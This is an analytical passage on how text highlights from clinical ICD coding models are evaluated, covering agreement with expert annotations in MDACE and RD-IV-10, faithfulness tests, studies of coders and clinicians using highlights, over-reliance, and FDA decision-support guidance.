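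## Comparing highlights with the evidence clinical experts mark

Mullenbach and colleagues needed a physician to rate each of CAML's snippets, and a new method would have needed new ratings. Having experts mark the supporting text once takes less work, because researchers can then score any number of methods against those evidence spans. Two public collections make this possible for ICD coding, but their annotators followed different instructions, which affects every score calculated from them.

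### Who marked the evidence

Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired two pairs of professional coders to annotate MIMIC-III records for the first collection, *MDACE*. One pair coded 302 hospital stays under inpatient billing rules. The other coded 52 of the same stays under the rules for professional fees ("Profee" coding), which cover individual clinicians' work.

The inpatient coders marked sufficient evidence, following the normal practice of stopping once they had enough to justify a code and ignoring equally good evidence later in the record. The Profee coders marked complete evidence, meaning every passage that supports a code. The inpatient records had about 13 spans each and the Profee records about 107. A typical span was two tokens long.

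Before the main work, the two coders in each pair independently annotated the same three records. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.53 for the inpatient pair and 0.24 for the Profee pair. After the coders reviewed each other's work and a supervisor settled the remaining disputes, alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The earlier figures are a better guide to how closely two coders working alone would agree on which text to mark. The later figures mainly show that the coders could settle their differences, although *Code Like Humans* (2025), which uses MDACE to test a multi-agent AI coding system, quotes them as a sign of quality.

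One common cause of the early disagreement was that the coders marked the same or similar evidence in different places. Another was that some recorded optional codes, such as those for symptoms, and others did not.

The MDACE coders also assigned the codes from scratch, and only 45.1% of the original MIMIC codes for the inpatient stays appear in their version. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because over 37% of the stays had no operative notes and coding rules had changed over the years. The difference makes it harder to test a model trained on the original codes. Li and colleagues measured PLM-ICD's precision@8 (the share of its eight highest-scoring codes that are correct) at 78.0% against the original codes and 55.3% against MDACE's codes for the same stays.

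Li and colleagues built the second collection, RD-IV-10, partly to avoid this mismatch. They gave two annotators 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV with the codes already assigned, and asked them to mark all the text that supported each code. The annotators had degrees in medicine but were not professional coders. They marked drugs and indirect evidence as well as explicit diagnoses.

| | MDACE | RD-IV-10 |
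|---|---|---|
| discharge summaries | 354 | 150 |
| evidence spans | 4,992 | 5,391 |
| spans per summary | 14.1 | 35.9 |
| codes per summary | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| tokens per span | 2.1 | 5.4 |

The MDACE figures in this table are Li and colleagues' own count, which covers only discharge summaries and includes 52 of them twice because both pairs of coders annotated them. MDACE has about 9,500 spans across all note types.

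One annotator marked all of RD-IV-10, and the other marked some of the codes in 13 summaries to check the quality. Their agreement F1 was 53.3% for tokens and 31.6% for whole spans. On average, the second annotator marked 80% of the first annotator's tokens, but the first marked only 44% of the second's. The collection therefore leaves out a good deal of text that another medically trained reader would have included.

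Some of the disagreement on spans is trivial. In one case, both annotators marked "MRSA UTI", but the comparison counted a mismatch because one of them included the space after it. The agreement figures are still a useful benchmark for the models, since a method that agreed with the first annotator as well as the second one did would have a token F1 of only about 53%.

The annotators found no supporting text for 199 of the 2,422 codes (8%). Li and colleagues attribute most of these to errors by the original coders, but missing text is another possible cause. The code for past nicotine dependence appears more than 15 times among the 199, and a smoking history could easily have been in a section that the public release leaves out.

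### Four ways to count a match

Both collections can be scored in four ways. An exact match requires the same words in the same place. A position-independent match accepts the same words anywhere in the document and counts repeated words once. Either kind can apply to whole spans or to single tokens. In each case,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of the highlighted text that the expert also marked, and recall is the share of the text the expert marked that is also highlighted.

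Suppose an expert reading the invented heart failure note marks "heart failure" in the impression and nothing else. A method highlights "heart failure" in the history line, along with "furosemide". The scores are:

| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact span | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exact token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| position-independent span | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| position-independent token | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |

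The same highlight fails completely on two measures and does fairly well on the other two. Position-independent scoring suits repetitive notes better, but it also gives credit for the right words in the wrong context, such as "heart failure" in a relative's medical history.

### Removal tests on three coding models

Li and colleagues tested the attention highlights of PLM-ICD, LAAT and CAML for faithfulness before comparing them with the experts' spans. They kept or removed the 200 tokens with the most attention, and measured the change in precision@8 instead of the change in probability. On the full set of MIMIC-IV codes, precision@8 was:

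| Model | Whole text (%) | Only the 200 tokens (%) | Without the 200 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 69.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 |
| LAAT | 69.0 | 60.5 | 18.7 |
| CAML | 66.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |

PLM-ICD kept about 90% of its precision when given only the 200 tokens with the highest attention, which made up 13% of the text. Removing those tokens cut its precision roughly in half. Its attention therefore identifies text that matters to its predictions, although a comparison with 200 random tokens would show how much of the effect comes from the ranking.

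LAAT's score fell far more than PLM-ICD's when the tokens were removed. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps PLM-ICD extract relevant information from the remaining text. Repetition would have a similar effect, since a second mention of a diagnosis may remain in the text. CAML scored lowest with only the 200 tokens and highest without them, so its attention seems to be the least useful guide of the three. But the models may respond differently to broken text, and these raw scores are a weak basis for comparing them.

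### What a 200-token highlight does to the score

To assess plausibility, Li and colleagues compared several kinds of highlight with the experts' spans on 64 of the summaries. Some highlights came from language models, including Google's Gemini 2 Flash, and others from an existing dataset that links medical terms in the text to standard concepts. The table gives the position-independent token results. The last column, calculated from Li and colleagues' counts, gives the highest F1 each source could have reached given the length of its highlights.

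| Source of highlight | Tokens highlighted | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Highest possible F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 18,935 | 26.7 | 61.9 | 37.3 | 60.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 20,708 | 24.4 | 62.0 | 35.0 | 56.5 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 120,777 | 4.8 | 56.4 | 8.8 | 15.7 |
| LAAT attention | 121,292 | 3.9 | 50.4 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| CAML attention | 114,766 | 3.5 | 43.0 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
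| linked terms | 4,292 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 68.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the coding models' highlights do not align with human explanations. The F1 column seems to support this, but the attention scores could not have been much higher.

Attention highlights contain a fixed amount of text for each code rather than each summary, and this limits their precision and F1. At the 200-token setting, CAML's highlights for the 64 summaries contain 194,791 tokens, or about 15 highlights of 200 tokens per summary, one for each code. The experts marked about 13 tokens per code. A 200-token highlight that contained all 13 would have a precision of 6.5% and an F1 of about 12%. Position-independent scoring raises these limits slightly because it counts repeated words once.

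(The paper labels the attention results as 200 tokens, but they match its detailed figures for the top 10% of each summary. With exactly 200 tokens, the F1 would be 8.5% for PLM-ICD and 5.9% for CAML, so the difference hardly matters.)

PLM-ICD's recall was not far below Gemini's (56% of the experts' words, compared with 62%), but it highlighted more than six times as many words. Long highlights can include some of the experts' words by chance, especially when a word counts as a match anywhere in the text. When matches also had to be in the same position, PLM-ICD's recall was 32%. Highlighting a random tenth of the text would capture about a tenth of the tokens the experts marked, so PLM-ICD's attention did roughly three times as well as chance.

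Shorter highlights reduce the disadvantage but don't remove it. In a separate test on the 50 most frequent codes, Li and colleagues took only 50 tokens per code from PLM-ICD. Its F1 was 12.0% and could have been at most about 29%, while Gemini's was 31.4%.

A better cutoff might change the result considerably. When Edin and colleagues tuned the cutoff on a separate set of MDACE summaries, attention from a similar model reached an F1 of 36.6%. The cutoff probably explains much of the gap between 8.8% and 36.6%, but not all of it, because the two collections also differ in other ways. The practical complaint still holds, because a coder would find it tiring to read a 200-token highlight for every code.

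Gemini also had an easier task, because Li and colleagues gave it the code and its description and asked for related passages. Like the description-matching snippets in the CAML evaluation, its highlights would be the same whichever model had assigned the code, so they cannot explain PLM-ICD's predictions.

### Learning to mark what the annotators marked

Adding examples of the annotators' work to the prompt improved Gemini's agreement with them substantially. For each of the five most frequent codes, Li and colleagues took examples from five summaries and tested on the rest. Position-independent token F1 changed as follows:

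| Code | Without examples (%) | With examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| high blood pressure | 32.2 | 66.4 |
| high blood lipids | 59.7 | 78.2 |
| long-term use of anticoagulants | 43.3 | 54.8 |
| atrial fibrillation | 34.8 | 56.2 |
| type 2 diabetes without complications | 37.4 | 44.8 |

For high blood pressure, Gemini's recall was 93% without examples and only 94% with them. Almost all the gain came from highlighting fewer words, 152 instead of 411. The examples probably taught Gemini how much text the annotators tended to mark rather than what high blood pressure is.

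Some of the examples are also questionable. The annotators' evidence for long-term use of anticoagulants includes aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs. Antiplatelets have their own code, and the annotators marked the same drugs as evidence for that code too. The evidence for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, includes "Troponinemia", a raised level of a protein that indicates damage to the heart muscle. A method that correctly left these out would score lower.

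Li and colleagues also trained PLM-ICD's attention to match Gemini's highlights. This raised its F1 against the experts only from 12.2% to 13.2% and left its coding accuracy about the same. They got much better results by using the highlights to train a model that labels each token directly with the code it supports, a technique called named entity recognition (NER). With 5,000 training summaries, this model's position-independent F1 for whole spans was 30.6%, higher than Gemini's 23.0%.

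The NER model coded somewhat less accurately than a PLM-ICD model trained on the same 5,000 summaries. Its average F1 over codes, which weights rare and common codes equally, was 53.5%, compared with 61.1% for PLM-ICD. But its highlights are tied much more closely to its codes than attention highlights are, because it codes a summary by labeling passages in it. The labels still do not show how the model chose them, such as whether it learned to label every mention of "hypertension" or only those that refer to the patient.

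### Near misses and wrong turns in MDACE

A coder can't tell from a single F1 score what kind of mistake to expect. In their 2025 analysis of MDACE, Beckh and colleagues therefore sorted highlights into five types. An "empty" highlight contains no tokens because none scored above the cutoff. An "exact" match contains the same tokens as the experts' evidence. A "proximate" match overlaps every passage the experts marked, and any extra tokens lie within ten tokens of one. A "partial" match misses at least one passage or includes tokens farther away. A "no match" highlight doesn't overlap the experts' evidence.

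The proximate type is based on the idea that a coder often needs only to be guided to the right part of the text. This standard is sensible for finding evidence, but a ten-token window can easily include a neighboring diagnosis in a list.

Beckh and colleagues applied these types to two models trained by Edin and colleagues, one with expert spans and one without. Both used AttInGrad scores, which combine attention and gradients. The test set had 586 cases in 61 discharge summaries. The span-trained model highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of the cases. Empty highlights were rare, and exact matches were much less common than overlaps of some kind.

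The true figure may be higher, because about half of the highlights that had no overlap with the experts' spans contained the same words as those spans, or close equivalents, from elsewhere in the summary (46% for the span-trained model and 53% for the other). Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged this from the highlighted strings without the surrounding text, so some of these highlights may have referred to a different time or person.

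The two models had the same match type in 74% of cases. Exact matches tended to involve well-defined terms such as "anemia" and "osteoarthritis". Both models failed on "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" in capitals, which the tokenizer had split into nine pieces. Highlights with fewer words more often belonged to codes the model had missed.

A coder could not use the span-trained model's confidence to decide which highlights to trust. The model's average predicted probability was 0.61 when the highlight exactly matched the experts' evidence, 0.69 when it partially matched, and 0.47 when it did not overlap the evidence at all.

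Some highlights included a drug along with the diagnosis, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". Others included a related condition, such as "anxiety" for a depression code. Beckh and colleagues ask whether the model is mistaken or correct in such cases. A drug the patient was taking before admission is a clue to an existing disease, while one prescribed after the diagnosis adds no evidence for it, and the highlight does not show which kind of drug it is.

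### Ten models and seventeen cases

Many methods aim to find just enough evidence to justify a code, but some tasks require all the evidence in the text. In psychiatric care, for example, the number and severity of signs such as self-harm can affect both billing and the decision to keep a patient in the hospital. Beckh, Heuser and Rüping (2025), in *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles*, tested whether several models together could find more of the evidence than a single model.

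They took ten models with the same architecture and similar accuracy, which differed only in their random starting points. Each produced a highlight with AttInGrad, and the researchers combined all the highlighted tokens. They did this for ten models trained without expert spans and ten trained with them:

| Training | Measure | Single model (average) | Ten models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| without expert spans | recall | 0.60 | 0.87 |
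| without expert spans | precision | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| with expert spans | recall | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| with expert spans | precision | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Combining the models' highlights can never reduce recall. Compared with the best single model, it raised recall by 0.16 for models trained without expert spans and by 0.22 for those trained with them, and the combined highlights still contained only about 11 different tokens. Most of the gain came from the first few models. Among the models trained with expert spans, even the worst group of three had higher recall than the best single model.

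These results come from only 17 test cases, because few summaries in the test set had complete annotations with more than one span. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.16 runs from 0.06 to 0.26, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size remains uncertain.

On average, any two of the study's ten models shared only a little over half of their combined highlighted tokens, even though they coded about equally well. Either the highlights are faithful and models can reach the same codes from partly different words, or the highlights are unfaithful and the differences come from the explanation method. In both cases, combining the ten models' highlights gives a coder a good list of places to look, but it does not describe how any one model made its prediction. The researchers acknowledge this by using the word "evidence" rather than "explanation".

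### The effect of missing annotations

Most of these scores count highlights on unmarked text as errors. Suppose a summary mentions heart failure five times and a coder marks one mention. A method that highlights all five has an exact precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. A method that highlights only one mention scores 1 if it happens to choose the one the coder marked and 0 if it chooses any other, although one highlight is as good as the other.

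A developer also cannot easily guess which mention a coder will choose. Beckh and colleagues found that the inpatient evidence lay mostly near the beginning and the end of discharge summaries, so the first mention is not a reliable guess. They also compared the evidence for 331 codes that both pairs of coders had assigned in the same notes. The sufficient evidence should have been part of the complete evidence, but it was a strict subset for only 55 codes. This count understates the agreement somewhat, because strict subsets exclude identical sets.

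Position-independent scoring handles exact repetition, but not synonyms or other kinds of evidence. If the coder marked "heart failure", a method still loses points for highlighting "CHF", the usual abbreviation, or a low ejection fraction. The ensemble study found valid passages that the annotators had not marked, so its true precision is probably higher than reported.

Missing annotations penalize methods that find every mention and favor those that produce short highlights. Tuning the cutoff on such data therefore leads to shorter highlights, which may suit a coder who wants one good sentence but not an auditor who wants every mention.

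The annotators of RD-IV-10 marked drugs as support for a diagnosis, so a highlight on furosemide for heart failure could count as correct there. The same highlight would probably count as an error on MDACE, because its coders usually marked one short phrase. A better score on one collection may therefore reflect a closer match to its annotation instructions rather than better medical judgment.

### The same words under different rules

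The larger problem, even with perfect annotations, is that overlap scores don't measure how the model behaves without the highlighted words. If a faithful method highlights both mentions of "heart failure" in the invented note and an expert marks the same words, every overlap score is 1. But when both mentions are deleted, leaving only the ejection fraction and the increase in furosemide, the toy model's probability falls to 0.27 and it drops the code.

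Suppose a model drops the heart failure code when the words "heart failure" are deleted from a note. A cardiologist would still suspect heart failure from the rest of the note. A coder would also drop the code, but because no provider has stated the diagnosis. All three might highlight "heart failure" in the original note, but for different reasons.

The toy model ignores timing and family history just as it ignores negation. In each of these notes, the line shown is the only mention of the disease, and there is no furosemide:

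| Text | Toy model's probability | Would a coder assign a current diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| "impression: heart failure" | 0.73 | yes |
| "no evidence of heart failure" | 0.73 | no |
| "heart failure in 2009, since resolved" | 0.73 | no |
| "mother died of heart failure" | 0.73 | no |

A faithful highlight would mark "heart failure" in all four notes. It shows which words raised the probability, but not the rule the model applied to them. A model that handled negation and timing correctly could produce the same highlight for the first note.

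Copied text creates a similar difficulty. Clinicians often paste passages from earlier notes, so "impression: heart failure" may have been true last year and may now be out of date, with the wording unchanged. A careful coder would check the statement's date and author and compare it with the rest of the record. A highlight on the words cannot show whether the model made any of these checks.

The cutoff can also hide a shortcut. If it removes furosemide from the toy model's highlight because the drug counts for less than the diagnosis, the highlight matches the expert's perfectly, although the model still uses the drug. Raising the cutoff or filtering out drug names would likewise improve a system's plausibility score without changing its predictions.

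The experts' spans are also incomplete records of their reasoning. Beckh and colleagues paraphrase a note about a patient who had smoked for seven years "in the distant past". The coder marked only those four words as evidence for past nicotine dependence. The coder must have read the word "smoked", but the span doesn't include it. A model that highlighted the same four words would match the expert exactly, even if it had learned to assign the code whenever a note mentions the distant past.

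The usual tests cannot expose these differences because they score highlights only against expert evidence spans, which exist only where a human coder has decided that the code applies. The test set therefore contains notes that affirm the diagnosis, where a word-matching model and an expert are most likely to agree. If a model wrongly assigns heart failure after reading "no evidence of heart failure", there is no expert span for that code, so the highlight is not scored. Beckh and colleagues recommend at least reporting how many such false positives the evaluation leaves out. The highlights for these errors are among the most important for someone reviewing a model's codes to examine.

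Agreement with experts is still some evidence of how a model works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faithful highlights match the experts' spans in 80% of cases for a model that handles negation, 80% for a model that only matches words, and 20% for a model that relies mainly on drug mentions. A match then cuts the odds of the third model against either of the others by a factor of four, but it doesn't help distinguish the first two. A mismatch can be more informative. If a faithful highlight repeatedly falls on the hospital's letterhead, the model is clearly not relying on the evidence a coder would use.

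### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made a broader version of this argument in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. One of their main examples is a heatmap on a chest X-ray from a model that detects pneumonia. The brightest area may contain signs of infection, the edge of the heart and image texture with no medical meaning, and the map does not show which of these the model used. The clinician has to guess, and tends to assume that the model used the features a clinician would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods cannot justify trust in individual decisions, and recommend thorough testing of the model's performance instead.

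Highlights in text seem to leave less to guess than highlights on an image, because a word is more specific than a patch of pixels. But whether "heart failure" supports a code depends on the words around it, who wrote them and when, and the clinician still has to guess whether the model took these into account.

One reasonable answer to the argument is that performance tests give averages, while a coder who has to approve one code needs to know whether this record supports it. A highlight that leads to the right sentence helps with that, whatever rule the model used, because the coder can read the sentence and apply the correct rule. The highlight then serves as a search result, which can be useful without being faithful to the model. Beckh and colleagues have this use in mind when they count proximate matches as successes.

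Performance tests can also miss shortcuts that highlights would reveal. If furosemide predicts heart failure equally well in the training and test records, a model that relies on it may score highly until it is used in a hospital where doctors prescribe the drug differently. A faithful highlight on furosemide could help a developer notice the problem earlier. This use of highlights does not support the claim, which Ghassemi and colleagues reject, that a sensible highlight shows the model reached its decision in a sensible way.

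## How clinicians and coders use the highlights

A highlight that points readers to the relevant source text should help them find errors, work faster or make better decisions. Some studies measure these effects, while others ask people which explanations they prefer. Preferences are weak evidence of usefulness, because a clinician may like a highlight that doesn't change their decisions, or one that makes a wrong prediction more convincing.

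### What clinicians liked, and why

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States about a model that predicts death in the hospital from intensive-care admission notes. About 78% were nurses or nurse practitioners and 9% were physicians. Each participant saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation, in random order:

- LIME, which scores words by altering copies of the note, with a separate color for each outcome
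- attention, with the highest-weighted 30% of words in a single color
- similar patients, the three closest matches in the training data among patients who had the predicted outcome
- a written rationale from GPT-4, giving the main reasons for and against the predicted outcome

Fifteen participants preferred the written rationales, 12 preferred LIME, and none ranked attention first. Showing similar patients ranked last for use in practice, although more participants said it increased trust than said the same about either kind of highlight.

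Sixteen participants found the written rationales intuitive and 15 found them accurate. Some thought the rationales would help staff explain predictions to patients. Fourteen said LIME's highlights matched their thinking, and one gave "intubated" and "unresponsive" as good examples. Twenty-one complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome, and several disliked seeing words such as "of" and "with" highlighted. One participant said highlights save time, but written rationales go deeper when there is time to read them.

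Most of these comments are about plausibility. GPT-4 worked from the note and the predicted outcome, with no access to the model's calculations. Its rationale would have been just as persuasive if the model had relied on incidental wording. The most popular explanation was therefore much less closely connected to the prediction than LIME or attention, which both use the model itself. A highlighted "of" may be faithful if the encoder stores information about nearby words there, as Edin and colleagues suspect it does at punctuation marks.

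Showing similar patients could also build trust for a poor reason. If the model predicts death, the clinician sees three patients who died, even if the closest matches in the training data survived. The display would seem to support an incorrect prediction as much as a correct one.

Ten of the 15 participants who preferred written rationales, and nine of the 12 who preferred LIME, said their favorite would save considerable or significant time. These are guesses about a tool they had seen once. Hou and Wang did not time the participants or ask them to make a clinical decision. The researchers had also screened out obviously incorrect or irrelevant content from the examples, so the survey cannot show whether clinicians would notice a bad explanation.

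Clinicians can rate an explanation highly without learning how often the model is wrong, so high ratings are weak evidence that the predictions deserved trust. The model's micro-F1 was 87.9%. With two possible outcomes, micro-F1 normally equals accuracy, and predicting survival for every patient in the test set would have been right 89.6% of the time. However, the model did identify some deaths, which that rule never would.

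### Professional coders and untrained readers

In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2022), six certified coders and two annotators with no coding experience rated text snippets for 3,813 codes that a model had predicted from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Each code had two snippets, one from the attention weights of a transformer called RAC and the other from a linear model that imitates RAC, similar to the one Wood-Doughty and colleagues built for CAML. The raters did not know which method had produced each snippet.

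| Source of snippet | Coders: informative | Coders: highly informative | Untrained: informative | Untrained: highly informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 62.3% | 33.6% | 79.8% | 43.3% |
| linear imitation | 9.4% | 3.8% | 57.3% | 22.7% |

The untrained annotators rated six times as many of the imitation's snippets informative or highly informative as the coders did. Even for attention, only 39% of the snippets that at least one group called highly informative got that rating from both. A developer who tests highlights on untrained people could badly overestimate how much they would help a professional.

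The coders' low opinion of the imitation also casts doubt on the results Wood-Doughty and colleagues got from a classifier used in place of a physician.

A snippet's usefulness can depend on how the program cuts it. In one example, the method chose the four words "and right heart catheterization" for a dental caries code, though they have nothing to do with teeth. The program then added five words on each side, which happened to include "multiple dental extractions". A coder might find the resulting snippet useful, but only because of the added words. An extraction is a procedure, so the coder would still need to find a statement of the diagnosis.

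In Kim and colleagues' study, coders rated most of the attention snippets as relevant. The researchers conclude that their system can benefit professional coders but not people without the relevant expertise, which is a broader claim than the ratings support. No one in the study used the snippets to code a record, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare speed or accuracy with coding by hand. They also included only codes that both RAC and its imitation had predicted, and these codes may be easier than average.

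The ratings don't distinguish between correct and incorrect codes either. If the model proposes a wrong code, an irrelevant snippet gives the coder a useful warning. A relevant-looking snippet would be worse, but this study would count it as a success.

### Coding with a heatmap on the screen

Coding specialists in Taiwan take an average of 22 minutes per inpatient record, according to *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, so even a modest saving would add up. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, measured both time and accuracy with nine coders from a hospital in China. Three were the possible ways of working:

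- by hand, with only the record
- with the model's suggested codes
- with a full system called CliniCoCo, which added a heatmap over the text, similar past records and a control for the model's threshold

Each coder worked in only one of these modes, and all nine coded the same ten records. Both modes with suggestions took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30% to 40% less than coding by hand. The full system was slightly slower than suggestions alone, which the researchers attribute to the time coders spent using its extra functions. The time saving therefore seems to come from the suggested codes, and the heatmap may have reduced it slightly.

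Accuracy improved with suggestions and improved further with the full system. Senior coders reached an F1 of over 0.93 with the full system, compared with 0.72 by hand. Gao and colleagues describe this as a boost to the seniors' performance, but different people worked in each mode. With three levels of experience and three modes, there was on average one coder for each combination, so some of the difference could be due to the coders' individual skill.

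The extra accuracy is also hard to attribute to the heatmap, because the coders who had it also had the similar records and the adjustable threshold. In interviews, the coders approved of the similar records and said they would lower the threshold to see more suggestions. The published summary of the interviews includes no opinions on the heatmap. A fourth group with only suggestions and a heatmap would have helped to isolate the heatmap's effect.

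Interns gained the most from the full system, improving by about 0.25 in both precision and recall, but they still did worse than the model alone. They must have rejected some of its correct suggestions, accepted wrong ones or added errors. The heatmap did not make up for their lack of coding knowledge, which is consistent with the gap between coders and untrained readers in the snippet ratings.

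*MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a system for Chinese records, ties its evidence more closely to its decisions. For each diagnosis, it finds candidate codes and breaks each code into up to four parts: the cause, the site in the body, the type of disease process and the symptoms. It then searches the record for sentences that support each part. A language model uses the code's description and those sentences to decide whether there is enough evidence to recommend the code.

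Because that last step receives only the selected sentences, nothing else in the record can directly influence its decision. This is a stronger guarantee than a heatmap offers, although it doesn't show which words within the sentences mattered or whether the model interpreted them correctly. You et al. report that the system made coders significantly faster and more accurate in simulated coding. They tested the whole system, so the result doesn't show how much the evidence helped beyond the suggested codes.

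### When the model is wrong

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, a serious problem in which explanations lead people to accept more of a model's wrong suggestions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model suggests 100 codes, of which 90 are correct. Without highlights, a coder accepts 80 of the correct codes and 4 of the 10 wrong ones, making 86 right decisions. With highlights, the coder accepts 88 of the correct codes and 7 of the wrong ones, making 91 right decisions. Overall accuracy rises, but the coder accepts almost twice as many wrong codes. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to give people suggestions that they know to be wrong.

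*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomized study of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The clinicians read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model.

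Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4% higher with a standard model and explanations than without AI. This increase combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy fell by 11.3% with the biased model, and the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that in some cases the explanations showed anyone who could interpret them that the biased model was using low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A developer might have recognized this as a fault, but clinicians mostly did not correct for it when diagnosing patients.

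These explanations were heatmaps on medical images, so the result applies to text only by analogy. Bad explanations may be easier to spot in text, since many of the clinicians in Hou and Wang's survey noticed irrelevant highlighted words without prompting.

A shortcut such as "furosemide" looks sensible, so highlighting it would probably reassure a clinician more than highlighting "of". The image study is a good reason not to assume that text highlights protect people from a biased model, though it doesn't show how large the risk is.

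*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar concern from an expert group that the UK medicines and devices regulator convened. The group reviewed a pilot study in which clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy increased when they saw explanations for individual patients, but the group was also worried by over-reliance on the AI's suggestions. The models in the group's workshops predicted heart attacks from 22 recorded variables, such as age and smoking, rather than from notes.

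Alattal and colleagues use the term trust calibration for matching a person's trust to how reliable the system is. A good explanation would increase trust in correct outputs and reduce it in incorrect ones, so a single rating of trust cannot show whether an explanation is good.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

US law gives developers a reason to show clinicians how software arrived at a recommendation. Since 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions has been excluded from the definition of a medical device, so the device rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do not apply to it. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists four criteria that software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, which can include discharge summaries, and it must support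 a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The agency's current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it published in January and reissued later that month. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the last criterion in other ways. It makes four main recommendations, and a highlight helps with only one of them:

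| What the FDA recommends providing | What a highlight contributes |
|---|---|
| the software's purpose, intended users and patients | nothing |
| the information it needs, and of what quality | nothing |
| a plain account of how it works, its data and its test results | nothing |
| relevant facts about this patient, including what is missing or unexpected | the location of some relevant text, but not what is missing |

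The FDA gives the example of software that lists treatment options for severe kidney disease. The software identifies the practice guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and reports any expected information it could not find in the record. Similar software for heart failure would report that the ejection fraction is 30%, what limit the guideline sets, and that the record lacks a recent scan. A highlight would show only the ejection fraction, and the clinician would have to work out the guideline's limit and the missing scan.

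A highlight can help a clinician even if it is unfaithful. A link to "ejection fraction 30%" would help a cardiologist independently assess a suggestion of heart failure, even if the software hadn't used that line, as in the toy model. But the FDA also says that a clear understanding of how the software applied its logic to the patient will help the professional, and an unfaithful highlight would give the cardiologist a false impression of that logic. In its recommendations under this criterion, the FDA doesn't name any explanation method, but it says that some developers may need to test their software's usability.

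The FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, to help with planning, could avoid the agency's oversight, but software that predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to prompt an immediate response, could not. Adding a highlight to the second product would not change its purpose, even though highlights are quick to read.

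The guidance explains this partly through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. People may follow incorrect advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them. Highlights can at best help with the first problem, by giving the clinician a passage to check the advice against. When a model misses a diagnosis, it usually produces no suggestion or highlight to check.

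Software that only assigns billing codes probably doesn't need to meet this criterion, since the law separately excludes software for administrative support of a health care facility. A hospital would still have good reasons to show coders the supporting text.

### Finding a passage to check

The best-supported use of a highlight is to take a reader to a passage that they then read and judge for themselves. Professional coders found 62% of the attention snippets relevant, which is high enough for a highlight to be a sensible first place to look. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to read a snippet and 60 seconds to search for the evidence without one. If the snippet is enough 62% of the time and the coder searches in the other cases, the average is

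10 + 0.38 × 60 = about 33 seconds

That would save nearly half the time, but the times are invented, and the calculation assumes that reading 14 words is enough and that the coder always recognizes an inadequate snippet. In practice, the coder would need to open the surrounding text to check for negation, the date and the author of the entry, which would reduce the saving. The one study here that timed coders with a heatmap found that it saved no time beyond what the suggested codes saved.

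The evidence does not support letting people approve an output because its highlight looks right. Untrained readers approved many snippets that coders rejected, and a biased image model still misled clinicians who were shown explanations. The evidence also does not support replacing professional coders with less experienced staff guided by highlights, since interns with the full CliniCoCo system did worse than the model alone.

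Highlights are also a poor way to look for missed diagnoses, because a coder who reads only highlighted passages could miss a diagnosis that the model missed. Gao and colleagues found that coders with the full system corrected missing codes about three times as well as those working by hand, but a list of suggested codes would help with that even without a heatmap.

A hospital could check for over-reliance before adopting a system by mixing wrong codes into the suggestions for a set of test records. Coders would see highlights for a random half of the records. The hospital could compare how many wrong codes they accepted, how many correct ones they rejected and how long they took with and without highlights. The wrong codes should include some with convincing highlights, such as a heart failure code for a patient who takes furosemide for kidney disease.
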